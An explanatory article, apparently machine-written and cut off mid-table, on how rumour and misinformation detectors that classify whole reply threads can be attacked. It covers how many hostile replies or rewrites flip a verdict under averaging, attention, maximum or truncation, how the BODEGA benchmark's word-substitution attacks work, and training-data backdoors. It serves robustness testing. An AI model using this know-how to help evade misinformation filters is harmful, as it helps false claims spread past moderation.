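# Adversarial robustness of rumour and misinformation detectors that classify whole conversation threads

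## How thread classifiers work and what an attacker can change

Rumour detection separates posts that spread unconfirmed claims from posts that do not, usually with a model trained on labelled examples. The widely used survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) defines a rumour as circulating information that nobody has verified at the time of posting. It may turn out to be true, false or partly false, or it may remain unverified. But some published work uses the word only for false claims, so readers of test results have to check which meaning applies.

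Many detectors are thread classifiers. They take as input the post that makes a claim, the replies to it and sometimes the shares, and return one verdict for the whole thread. Anyone who replies therefore supplies part of the input, including people who want the verdict to be wrong.

### Why the replies matter

Replies express a stance, or attitude, towards the claim. *Do they think it's true?*, a post from PHEME, a European research project on rumours, cites several studies in which rumours later proved false drew more denials and questions than rumours later confirmed. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) sorted replies into agreement, disagreement, appeals for more information and plain comment.

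In an invented thread, the source post says that the Mill Street bridge has collapsed. Ana asks where the author heard this. Ben replies that he is standing on the bridge and it is fine. Cleo answers Ben, telling him to get off it. Dev writes that his cousin saw it collapse. A person would probably give Ben's reply the most weight, discount Dev's a little and ignore Cleo's.

Few replies in real threads deny or question a rumour. The dataset for a 2017 stance competition that PHEME describes held 4,519 posts in 297 threads. Of these, 66% were comments, 8% were denials and 8% were questions, so there was little more than one denial per thread. The winning system reached 78.4% accuracy on stance without labelling a single post as a denial. People find the task hard too. In the 2015 study by Zubiaga and colleagues, individual annotators matched the majority label for a reply's stance only 62.2%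 of the time. The same study found that users tend to support a rumour while it is unverified, and that the median false rumour took over 14 hours to resolve, against about two hours for a true one. Early replies are therefore a weak guide to whether a rumour is true. If a classifier relies on denials and questions, an attacker's posts compete only with those few replies, not with the whole thread.

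### Three ways to feed a thread to a model

The simplest design joins all the posts into one text. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, did this for the rumour task in BODEGA, their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. The bridge thread becomes a single string, from the announcement to Dev's cousin. The model splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), produces a score, and labels the thread a rumour if the score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Any word can change how the model interprets any other, so Dev's post may alter the effect of Ben's. The string no longer shows that Cleo was answering Ben. One of the BODEGA classifiers accepts at most 512 tokens, so the rest of a longer thread has no influence on its score.

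A different design encodes each post separately as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and then combines the vectors:

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of post $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Equal weights give a plain average. With attention, the model computes a weight for each post, and after training it may give Ben's post more weight than Cleo's. A last layer turns $z$ into the score. Ben's vector stays the same whatever Dev writes, but because the weights must add up to 1, each new post reduces the weights of the others.

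Han, Gao and Ciravegna (2019), in *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation*, used a similar design. They turned each post into 300 numbers. Because their data did not preserve who had answered whom, they passed the source post and the 24 most recent replies to a neural network as one sequence. With such a window, 24 late replies would fill every reply slot, however many people had replied before them.

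The reply-tree design keeps the links. In the bridge thread Ana, Ben and Dev hang from the source post and Cleo hangs from Ben. Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, built Bi-GCN, which later robustness studies often attack. It starts from a vector of word weights for each post, over a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and updates all the vectors in layers:

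$$H_k = \sigma(\hat{A}H_{k-1}W_{k-1})$$

Each row of $H$ is the vector for one post. The matrix $\hat{A}$ records the links between posts, including one from each post to itself, scaled by the number of links. $W$ holds learned values, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A post's new vector is therefore a learned mixture of its own old vector and those of the posts linked to it.

Bi-GCN runs two such networks side by side, one passing information from each post down to its replies and the other passing it from replies up to the post they answer. After one upward layer, Ben's vector includes information from Cleo's joke, and the source post's vector includes information from Ana's, Ben's and Dev's posts. After the second layer, the source post's vector also includes information from the joke. The model then averages the vectors of all five posts in each network, joins the two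 averages and classifies the result.

To improve accuracy, Bian and colleagues attach a copy of the source post's vector to every post at each layer. The average of identical copies is the copy itself, so this part of the summary does not fade as a thread grows. In the downward network, the source post has no parent, and the equations imply that added replies cannot alter its copy. In the upward network, the copy already includes information from direct replies, so an attacker can change it by adding some. How much the downward network's unchanged copy protects the classifier depends on how the final layers have learned to use it.

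Other tree models use different components. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SINCon*, describe the common design as an encoder, a graph neural network and a readout, which may take the mean or the maximum across posts. *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer* (2026) argues that graph networks concentrate on direct replies and miss longer exchanges. Its model instead works on chains (Ana alone, Ben followed by Cleo, and Dev alone). *C³T* (2026) mentions recent methods that weight links by the time between posts, so an attacker can also manipulate posting times.

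Large language models now do part of this work. Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, review systems in which several copies of a model separate supporting comments from opposing ones and debate before reaching a verdict. They also report a 2025 finding by Zeng and colleagues that language models can reason about a rumour from its replies but do worse when the thread is long and highly structured. Models have changed considerably since then, so that weakness needs measuring again. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) combines language models with graph learning. It adds an artificial node to the reply tree and reaches a verdict by predicting a link.

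Casanova and Alvarez left reply trees out of their own study because deep threads with mixed opinions are uncommon on Truth Social, and long language-model runs on each of their almost 15 million posts would have cost too much. They used a smaller trained classifier, then a keyword filter, then two checks by GPT-4o mini. Leaving out replies loses any information they might have added, but it also prevents attacks through hostile replies, which can mislead language models too.

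### The datasets behind most tests

A robustness figure depends on the threads that produced it, and the usual collections differ both in length and in what their labels record.

PHEME, named after the project, comes from the 2015 study by Zubiaga and colleagues. Once the facts were established, journalists went through widely retweeted posts about nine news events and marked each source post as a rumour or not. A rumour here means a claim that was unverified, and a separate label marks whether it proved true.

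Han and colleagues enlarged five of those events and added a sixth, the Boston marathon bombings, by labelling new threads automatically. They labelled a candidate post a rumour if its text had a similarity of at least 0.8018 to a known rumour, and a non-rumour if it resembled none of them. The rumour threshold was right about 90% of the time on a general paraphrase test, so some labels are surely wrong. In one of their examples, a post about a 20-year-old student held hostage matched a rumour about a baby.

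The augmented threads are also short, and their length differs between classes. In the Charlie Hebdo event, which BODEGA reserves for development and attack tests, the median rumour thread has 5 replies and the median non-rumour thread has 16. The original PHEME medians were 12 and 15 respectively. When Han and colleagues removed some of the non-rumour threads, they kept every one with more than ten replies, which probably explains part of the gap. A classifier trained on such data could learn to label long threads as non-rumours. If it did, almost any added reply might help an attacker, whatever its wording. Testers should rule this out before attributing an attack's success to its text.

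Twitter15 and Twitter16 are still in use, for example in *TRGCN* (2026). They have four labels (non-rumour, true, false and unverified rumour) taken from debunking websites. The Weibo set draws on the platform's service for reporting misinformation. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, Bian and colleagues call the two Weibo classes false rumours and true rumours, while most other papers call the second class non-rumours.

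| Dataset | Threads | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PHEME, nine events | 2,695 rumour, 4,812 non-rumour | about 12 replies per rumour thread |
| Augmented PHEME, after filtering | 3,828 rumour, 7,351 non-rumour | median by event: 2 to 8 replies (rumour), 3 to 20 (non-rumour) |
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | average 223 posts, minimum 55 |
| Twitter16 | 818 | average 251 posts, minimum 81 |
| Weibo | 4,664 | average 816 posts, minimum 10 |
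| Large Twitter set | 498 rumour, 494 non-rumour | average 1,111 posts, minimum 10 |

The average in the last row is probably much higher than the size of a typical tree. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1,111 posts per tree, but their largest tree has 62,827, more than 5% of the whole collection. The posts in a tree may also not all belong to one conversation. *Call Attention to Rumors* (2017) describes a Twitter set with the same number of rumours, 498, whose makers searched for keywords from stories on the fact-checking site Snopes and pooled everything they found about an event. The tree sets also count shares, many of which add no text. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many independent voices an attacker would face under a single post.

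Copies of these sets also differ because the large Twitter set and the Weibo set were released as post IDs without text, so each team has to download the posts again. *Rumour Detection via News Propagation Dynamics and User Representation Learning* (2019) reports that about 13.8% of the tweets were no longer available by then.

GossipCop is a dataset for a different task, classifying celebrity news stories as fake or real. It is part of FakeNewsNet, which contains 23,900 automatically labelled items according to *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026). The graph networks in that paper link articles with similar wording and use no replies. A graph neural network that scores well on this data may therefore not have used threads at all.

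### Who can change what

The author of the source post controls its wording. Rewording the post changes the input in all three designs, and Bi-GCN feeds the source post into every layer. The new wording must still tell people that the bridge has collapsed, or the post no longer spreads the rumour.

Anyone with an account can reply to a thread, choosing the text, the post to answer and the timing, and can do so again from other accounts. Zhang and colleagues model this as a set of new messages, limited in number by a budget, each attached to exactly one existing message. The attacker does not have to write the text. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, cite work in which the attack selectively inserted comments by real users.

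Accounts can also share the source post. In a tree that includes shares, each one adds a node and a link. Only shares with a comment change the input to a classifier that works from joined text.

On a platform built like Twitter, none of these people can edit or delete a stranger's reply, so Ben's correction stays up unless Ben or the platform removes it. Some sites also let authors delete comments under their own posts, and a test for such a site should include that power. Some published tests ignore these limits. Przybyła and colleagues let an attack modify any text in the thread, including follow-up messages, and argue that anonymous accounts can post replies. But being able to post a new reply doesn't let an attacker edit Ben's. A test that edits existing replies can still show how brittle a classifier is, but it does not measure what an outsider could do.

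These are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a classifier that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns a weakness. Wei and colleagues describe a version called a backdoor, in which the attacker plants a pattern of sharing and replying in the training data so that the detector fails whenever that pattern appears. Datasets built by keyword search or automatic labelling seem vulnerable to poisoning, because a stranger's posts can enter the training set without anyone reading them.

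### What the attacker knows and wants

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internal values and can calculate which change would move the score most. Przybyła and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a platform's filter, because platforms seldom publish their models and often update them. They test with grey-box access instead, where the attacker knows the general design, has the training data and sees a numerical score for each query. The score is very useful to the attacker because it shows small gains that don't change the verdict. If a new reply lowers the bridge thread's score from 0.95 to 0.70, the attacker learns that the reply helped, even though the verdict is still "rumour". Przybyła and colleagues concede that platforms currently reveal almost no such information.

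With black-box access, the attacker knows neither the model's design nor its internal values. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to any attack that uses only inputs and outputs, and an output may well include a score. Because usage varies, it is safer to check what the attacker saw after each query and how many queries the test allowed. An attacker who cannot query the real system may train a surrogate model on similar data, plan the attack on the surrogate and hope it also works on the real system.

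Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack here starts from a rumour that the classifier has correctly detected and tries to make it pass as a non-rumour. An untargeted attack succeeds if the verdict changes at all, even if the change corrects an earlier mistake, so the two success rates are not comparable. Only the untargeted rate covers the harm done when a crowd of hostile accounts gets an accurate report flagged as a rumour. A rumour may also be true, so a successful targeted attack does not always let a falsehood through.

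## How many posts it takes to change a verdict

An attacker who can only add replies has to outweigh the posts already in the thread. How many replies that takes depends on how the classifier combines the posts. The simplest design scores each post between 0 (typical of a non-rumour) and 1 (typical of a rumour) and averages the scores, so the number can be found with simple algebra. In the examples below, the classifier labels a thread a rumour if the average is at or above the threshold.

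### Counting posts under an average

Suppose a thread has $n$ posts with an average score of $S$, the threshold is $t$, and every hostile reply scores $a$, which is less than $t$. After $m$ hostile replies the average is $(nS + ma)/(n + m)$. It falls below the threshold once

$$m > \frac{n(S-t)}{t-a}$$

The numerator is the thread's surplus, the total amount by which its posts exceed the threshold. The denominator is how much of that surplus each hostile reply removes.

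Suppose a detector averages post scores and has a threshold of 0.5. A thread of 20 posts that each score 0.8 has a total surplus of 20 × 0.3, or 6, above the threshold. Each hostile reply that scores 0 removes 0.5 of that surplus, so twelve replies bring the average to exactly 0.5 and the thirteenth changes the verdict.

Changing the verdict takes fewer posts if the attacker rewrites existing ones instead of adding new ones, because each rewrite removes a high score as well as adding a low one. If every post scores $S$, the attacker must rewrite more than $n(S-t)/(S-a)$ of them. Here that is 7.5, so eight rewrites are enough. Outsiders usually can't edit replies, so they still need 13 new posts.

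A long thread does not always have a large surplus, because most replies are plain comments, and a comment that scores 0.5 adds nothing to the surplus. If four posts score 1 and sixteen score 0.5, five hostile replies flip the thread, the same number as without the sixteen comments. In *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*, Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020) used a few telling words as a rough measure of how openly a crowd judges a claim. The word "fake" occurred in 14.1% of the threads in Twitter15 but in only 2.2% of those in PHEME. The number of replies in a PHEME thread may therefore be a poor guide to how many hostile replies would flip its verdict.

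Raising the threshold makes rumours easier to hide and accurate reports harder to mislabel. With a threshold of 0.7, three hostile replies would hide the 20-post rumour. If an accurate report has 20 posts that each score 0.2, attackers whose replies score 1 need 13 replies to get it labelled a rumour at a threshold of 0.5 and 34 at 0.7. In *Test Resistance*, Ylvisaker (1977) defined separate measures of a test's resistance to acceptance and to rejection. A robustness report on a thread classifier likewise needs separate counts for hiding a rumour and for getting an accurate report labelled as one.

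The figure of 13 holds only if each post's influence on the result is bounded, the thread has a wide margin, the classifier processes all 20 posts, and no single mistake affects many posts at once.

### The median and the breakdown point

The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. If the classifier uses it instead of the average, 19 hostile replies leave the result at 0.8, because the middle score still comes from an honest post. With 20, half the scores are 0 and half are 0.8, so the median is 0.4 and the verdict changes. Rewriting ten posts has the same effect.

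Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data, measures this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can push a result to any value. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, credit the finite-sample version, in which $k$ of the $n$ observations are replaced with any values, to Donoho (1982) and to Donoho and Huber (1983). Replacing one observation can move a mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$. The median's is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 posts, that is 10/20.

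The share differs slightly if the attacker adds observations instead of replacing them. For that case, *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives $1/(n+1)$ for a weighted mean and one half for the median. In the example, that is one bad post out of 21 for the mean and 20 out of 40 for the median.

The average withstood 13 posts in the example only because every score had to stay between 0 and 1, whereas the definition lets a bad value be as extreme as the attacker likes. Without that limit, a single reply scoring −5.6 would pull the average of the 20-post thread down to 0.495. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved a related result, that a broad family of estimators reaches a breakdown point of one half if each observation's pull is bounded and never weakens as the observation moves further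 out.

Despite the median's high breakdown point, the average withstands more hostile replies in some threads. If hostile replies score 0.3 instead of 0, the average withstands 30 of them and the median only 20. When all honest posts have the same score, the average withstands more whenever that score is further above the threshold than the hostile score is below it. The median also loses its advantage when honest posts disagree. If 16 posts score 1 and four score 0, the average score is still 0.8, but 13 added replies scoring 0 flip the thread under either rule.

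The breakdown point also doesn't cover small changes to every post. If all 20 scores fall by 0.31, the mean and the median both drop to 0.49. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, using classifiers that recognise objects from a set of points in space. These classifiers encode each point separately and then pool the results, much as some thread classifiers do with posts. The attack could shift every coordinate by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team trained a network called PointNet on attacked examples, and its accuracy under attack was 25.1% when it pooled by sum, 16.1% by maximum and 7.5% by median.

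Few people can alter a whole thread this way, but whoever wrote the source post sometimes can. In Bi-GCN, rewording that post changes the representation of every reply.

### Designs in which a few posts decide

Several common designs make the verdict on the 20-post thread much easier to change. The table assumes that hostile posts score 0, except in the row for a sum, where a post can add any amount of evidence. The row for a text limit assumes that the classifier averages the first 12 posts and ignores the rest.

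| How the classifier combines posts | Added posts needed | Rewritten posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 10 |
| Attention, with more than 0.375 of the weight on one hostile post | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of unbounded evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | no number is enough | 20 |
| Average of the first 12 posts | 5 early ones; late ones have no effect | 5 of the first 12 |

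**Attention.** If one hostile post gets a share $w$ of the attention, the thread's score becomes $0.8(1-w)$, which is below 0.5 when $w$ exceeds 0.375. In a plain average of 21 posts, each post has a weight of only 0.048. Attention can give one post much more weight because it usually passes each post's relevance score through an exponential function before dividing by the total. A post whose relevance score is $\Delta$ higher than that of the others counts as $e^{\Delta}$ ordinary posts. To flip the example thread alone, the hostile post has to count as more than 12 ordinary posts, which takes a lead of about 2.5. With 200 honest posts, ten times as many, the necessary lead rises only to about 4.8.

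Concentration also makes attention useful. Khoo and colleagues built a thread classifier called PLAN that ends in a weighted sum of this kind, and they used the weights to explain its verdicts. In one example, the model gave the highest weight to a reply that accused a news outlet of not needing facts. A person might well choose the same reply, but a reply written by an attacker to resemble decisive evidence could also get a high weight.

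The calculation also leaves out the 12 layers that PLAN passes the posts through before it computes the final weights. In these layers, each post's vector can take in information from all the others, so a hostile reply can change what the honest posts contribute even if its own final weight is small. Testers who want to know a reply's influence should remove it and run the classifier again, because its attention weight alone may be misleading.

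A detector can add up the evidence from each post, which is reasonable when posts are independent. One way is to convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "rumour" to the probability of "non-rumour", and sum the results. A score of 0.8 becomes 1.39, so 20 such posts total 27.7. A single reply at −28 would reverse the verdict. Its probability of "rumour" would be less than one in a trillion, which is far more certainty than any reply justifies, but an uncapped model can still produce it. If the designer restricts each post's probability to between 1% and 99%, one post can subtract at most 4.6, and the attacker needs seven.

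If a detector uses the minimum of the posts' scores, one reply scoring 0 sets the score of the whole thread. If it uses the maximum, low-scoring replies cannot reduce this rumour's score, but one high-scoring reply could get an accurate report labelled a rumour. The effect is harder to predict in neural networks, which often take the maximum separately for each number in the posts' vectors. Later layers may treat a high value as evidence for either verdict.

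Experiments on point clouds show how much the choice of pooling can matter. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, used full access to the model to move one point in each correctly classified object. This changed the class of 98.7% of the objects with maximum pooling, 16.7% with a sum and 0.9% with a median. In *Robust Pooling through the Data Mode* (2021), a classifier with maximum pooling fell from 87% to 61% accuracy when objects contained 200 random outlying points, and to 57% with 400. These rates do not carry over to threads, because an attacker cannot adjust a sentence as smoothly as a coordinate, but they are a reason to test maximum pooling with a single reply before trying larger attacks.

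Many classifiers built on older language models accept 512 tokens. *The Branch Not Taken* (2024), which predicts where Reddit conversations will split, removed tokens from longer inputs until they fitted. If each post takes 40 tokens, only 12 whole posts fit. A hostile reply after the cut has no effect, but an early one pushes an honest post out of the input, much as if that post had been rewritten. This is why five early additions are enough in the table. A design that keeps the latest posts, like that of Han and colleagues, is vulnerable to late replies instead. If a classifier averaged the source post and the 24 latest replies, ten late hostile replies could flip its verdict.

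Summarising posts can get around the limit. *Improved Target-specific Stance Detection on Social Media Platforms* (2022) replaces the first post with an automatic summary when a branch of the conversation is too long, which leaves more room for replies. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (2026) splits a Reddit thread into chunks, summarises and labels each one, and joins the results in order. The whole thread then contributes to the verdict, but the grouping can help an attacker. Suppose a classifier divided the 20 posts into five chunks of four, averaged each chunk and took a majority vote. Two rewritten posts would flip a chunk and three chunks would decide the vote, so an attacker would need six rewrites instead of eight.

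Newer language models accept much longer inputs. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* dismisses truncation as a practical concern for its own design, because the longest chain of posts in its Weibo data has 8,385 tokens and current models accept between 128,000 and 2 million. But a chain is only one path through the tree. At 40 tokens per post, an average Weibo thread of 816 posts would take about 33,000 tokens and fit easily. The largest tree in the Twitter set, with 62,827 posts, would take about 2.5 million, which is over even the highest limit. Even when every post fits, the model may give some of them almost no weight.

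### Replies that copy one another

An average counts every post, including copies, so 20 people who repeat the same sentence are as hard to outvote as 20 who checked the facts separately. But if that sentence is wrong, or the classifier misreads it, all 20 copies share the error.

If eight of the 20 posts copy one reply word for word, a classifier that encodes posts separately will give all eight the same score. If it wrongly scores that reply 0 instead of 0.8, the verdict flips, just as it would if an attacker had rewritten eight posts. An attacker who finds a reply that scores 0 can also post it 13 times without searching for new wording, and has to post fewer copies if real users repeat it.

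A standard formula from sampling statistics gives a sense of the loss. If the errors of any two posts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ posts are only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 posts are worth about seven. A thousand are worth slightly less than ten, and no number of further posts can take the total past ten. This measures how far to trust the honest average. It does not replace the count of hostile posts needed to move that average.

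Khoo and colleagues removed all retweets from Twitter15 and Twitter16, where they made up 89% and 90% of posts, assuming they added no new information. This left an average of 40.6 posts per Twitter15 thread, compared with the 223 usually reported when retweets are included. If all the posts scored 0.8, an attacker would need 134 hostile posts for the longer thread and 25 for the shorter one. An average PHEME thread, with 14.9 posts, would take nine. How a team prepares its data can therefore change a detector's apparent protection severalfold.

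Copies can also disrupt a filter that looks for unusual posts. Such a filter needs a measure of how much posts normally differ, often the median distance from the median. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 values in which five are equal. Changing one more value to match those five reduces this measure to zero. One extra copy in a thread could have the same effect, and every post whose score differs from that of the copies would then look extreme.

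### What real networks do

Real thread classifiers transform and mix the posts in their layers rather than simply averaging them, so each post may not have a fixed score to put into the formula. Experiments on other graphs show how far results can depart from the formula.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer graph network on Cora and Citeseer, two collections of linked documents, and tried every possible change to a single link of each document. Adding one link could change the predicted class of 79.57% of the documents in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer. Removing one link did so for only about 14%. One document whose predicted class changed had 12 links, and all its neighbours belonged to its own class. If each of those 12 neighbours had counted as a vote of 0.8, the attacker would have needed eight opposing votes.

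Chen and colleagues attribute the network's vulnerability to its weighted mean, which combines unbounded vectors. Replacing the mean with a median made the network more robust, and *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) and *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) develop smoother alternatives with a breakdown point of one half. However, the attackers in these studies could link a document to any other in the collection, which gave them more freedom than someone writing a reply has.

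The number of posts and the classifier's margin still matter in a setting closer to social media. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks on networks that judge a news item by the accounts that share it. The simulated attacker controlled some of those accounts and made them share other, real news as well. Against a graph convolutional network on data from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the success rate was 0.30 for fake items with fewer than ten engagements and 0.06 for those with at least 100. On GossipCop, the rates were 0.22 and 0.02. Items classified by a smaller margin were also easier to flip. For a network with attention, the success rate was 0.33 among PolitiFact items that scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.18 among the others.

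These figures are rough. There were only 62 PolitiFact targets, so some groups must be small. The success rate is the share of targets misclassified after the attack, which could include items the network had already got wrong. Still, the rate falls as engagement rises in both datasets and all three types of network.

In the same experiments, attention did not make the detector easier to attack than graph convolution did. The full attack succeeded on 92% of fake PolitiFact items with the graph convolutional network but on only 33% with the attention network. Wang and colleagues point to the low breakdown point of the weighted mean, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded on only 28% with GraphSAGE, which usually averages or sums the neighbours too. GraphSAGE combines that result with the item's own vector in a separate step, which may have helped. Attention can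 let one post dominate, but whether an attacker can make this happen depends on what the network has learned.

Wang and colleagues did not attack the tree of shares under a single post. They argue that an attacker would need many users to change the verdict on a tree, and that so many would be easy to spot. The arithmetic supports this argument when the thread is long and the classifier takes a plain average, but much less when the thread has five replies or the classifier takes a maximum.

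Przybyła and colleagues also suggest that having many posts protects a thread. Their untargeted attacks did worst on rumour threads, possibly because each post gives some indication of credibility and the attacker has to change many of them. The benchmark's score combines an attack's success with the similarity of the altered text to the original. On this task, the best untargeted attack scored between 0.20 and 0.32, depending on the classifier, while targeted attacks scored between 0.39 and 0.62. Thread length might explain part of the difference. If posts had the same scores as in the 20-post example, an attacker would need to rewrite three posts in this event's median rumour thread (five replies) and seven in its median non-rumour thread (16 replies). A classifier that leans towards "non-rumour" would also produce this pattern.

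Their manual check of the 20 highest-scoring attacks on rumour threads against their weakest classifier gives a reason for caution, because often only a word or two had changed. That classifier joins the thread's posts into one text, so nothing limits the influence of a single post.

The formula is most useful to a tester as a baseline. If a verdict flips after two replies when an average would have withstood 12, the tester can look for a dominant post, a maximum or a text limit. If the verdict holds after 30, the hostile replies may have been weak, because the formula assumes that the attacker can write replies that score 0. Only a certificate can rule out a stronger set of replies that would flip the verdict.

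## Testing with reworded posts

A simple way to test a thread classifier is to change words in the existing posts and check whether the verdict changes. Most results of this kind come from BODEGA, the benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, and from later attacks on the same threads. BODEGA's main experiment seemed to support the idea that a verdict is harder to change when the thread has many posts, but other results in the same paper and stronger attacks published since show much less protection.

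### How the test works

BODEGA covers rumour threads, hyperpartisan news articles, sentences containing propaganda, and claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. For the rumour task, Przybyła and colleagues trained classifiers on 8,694 threads about five news events and held out a sixth event, the Charlie Hebdo attack. They used 415 of its threads for the adversarial attacks and 2,070 for development. This split prevents a classifier from recognising a rumour just because the same story was in its training data.

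They tested four classifiers, all of which receive the thread as one joined text. BiLSTM is a small neural network that processes the text in both directions and has no earlier training. BERT is an older language model that the team fine-tuned for the task. The other two are the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a Google language model from 2024. An F-score is high only if a classifier finds most of the rumours and most of the threads it flags are rumours. The F-scores for rumours were modest, at 0.62 for BiLSTM, 0.75 for BERT, 0.76 for the smaller Gemma and 0.72 for the larger one.

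The team ran eight existing attack methods against each classifier. BERT-ATTACK, which produced many of the best results, first hides each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score changes. It then replaces the most influential words with alternatives from a language model until the classification changes. BAE works similarly but can also insert words. PWWS takes its replacements from a dictionary of synonyms, and TextFooler requires each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. Genetic and SememePSO keep a population of altered texts and build on the most promising ones. DeepWordBug changes individual characters so that an influential word is no longer in the classifier's vocabulary. SCPN paraphrases the whole text without using the classifier's scores.

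BODEGA does not limit the number of queries an attack can make, but it records how many each one makes. It also lets the attack alter other users' replies, so a tester who wants a more realistic result can allow changes only to the source post.

To test its own classifier, a team needs to leave one event out of the training data, choose attacks that suit the number of queries a real attacker could make, and read the altered threads. BODEGA saves each one that fools the classifier, with the changes marked. It accepts only classifiers with two labels, so a team whose detector was trained on Twitter15's four labels would first have to merge some of them.

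### How BODEGA scores an attack

Changing a verdict is easy if the attacker may replace the whole text. SCPN changed 41% of verdicts on rumour threads with about 11 queries each, but little of the original wording survived. BODEGA therefore multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{score} = C \times M \times K$$

$C$ is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the similarity of meaning. To compute it, the software splits both versions into sentences, pairs each sentence with its closest match, and averages the ratings from BLEURT, a model that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. $K$ is the character similarity, $1 - d/L$, where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and $L$ is the length of the longer text.

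Suppose the thread about the Mill Street bridge has five sentences and 300 characters, and the classifier calls it a rumour. An attack changes "collapsed" to "crumbled" in the source post, which takes six edits, so $K$ is 0.98. If BLEURT rates the altered sentence 0.8 and the other four 1, $M$ is 0.96. The score is 1 × 0.96 × 0.98, or 0.94, if the verdict changes, and 0 if it doesn't.

Now suppose the attack changes "collapsed" to "reopened" instead, which removes the rumour and makes the attack useless. The change takes seven edits, and even if BLEURT rates the altered sentence only 0.4, $M$ is still 0.88 and the score is 0.86, because the four unchanged replies raise the average. BODEGA also deducts points for changing the meaning of Ben's correction, which someone spreading a rumour has no reason to preserve. A tester can avoid both problems by measuring similarity for the source post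 separately from the replies.

The benchmark score is the average over all the threads attacked, including those where the attack failed. A score of 0.24 could therefore come from near-perfect changes to a quarter of the threads or from crude changes to most of them. A report should give the share of verdicts changed and both similarities alongside the score.

### Why rumour threads seemed to resist

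The table shows the best untargeted attack for each of BODEGA's four tasks, with results averaged over the four classifiers. The two similarity columns cover only the texts whose verdict changed.

| Task | Best method | Score | Verdicts changed | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of characters | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour threads | BERT-ATTACK | 0.25 | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 860 |
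| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 910 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 0.49 | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 887 |
| Fact checking | BERT-ATTACK | 0.57 | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 153 |

Przybyła and colleagues tentatively suggest that attacks are harder here because an attacker has to change many posts. That would be expected if the classifiers averaged posts, since changing one post would move the average only slightly, but these classifiers don't average them. They also point out that tweets are far from regular language, which makes attacks harder when the word suggestions come from models trained on well-formed text. They add that the similarity measure has trouble with tweets too, and they advise caution about the rumour results.

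That caution matters because the similarity measure accounts for about half the gap between threads and news articles. The score for news is 2.2 times as high as the score for threads. The attack changed 1.45 times as many verdicts on news, and its changes were rated 1.5 times as high for similarity of meaning. If the changes to threads had received the news articles' similarity rating of 0.63, the score for threads would have been about 0.37.

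Some of the low scores for threads also look like an artefact. The texts that BAE altered successfully had 98% character similarity to the originals but only 0.42 similarity of meaning. A 2% change is roughly one word in forty, so if a sentence in a tweet has about 12 words, the attack changed fewer than one sentence in three. The average should then have stayed near 0.7 even if every altered sentence scored 0, so unaltered sentences must have lost points too. BLEURT may score text full of usernames and links poorly, or the software may have split the altered thread into different sentences.

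Truncation is a weaker explanation. An attack may waste queries on words cut off by the classifier's length limit, but news articles are on average more than twice as long as these threads, and attacks on them succeeded more often.

The classifiers' modest accuracy doesn't directly explain the gap either, since the propaganda classifiers had even lower F-scores, between 0.49 and 0.68, and were easier to attack. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because a classifier with an F-score of 0.62 makes many mistakes, which an untargeted attack can correct.

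### Rumours the classifier had detected

When Przybyła and colleagues ran targeted attacks, the best score rose for all four classifiers. The two columns on the right show only BERT-ATTACK, first in the untargeted test and then in the targeted one.

| Classifier | Best untargeted score (queries) | Best targeted score (queries) | BERT-ATTACK: verdicts changed | BERT-ATTACK: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
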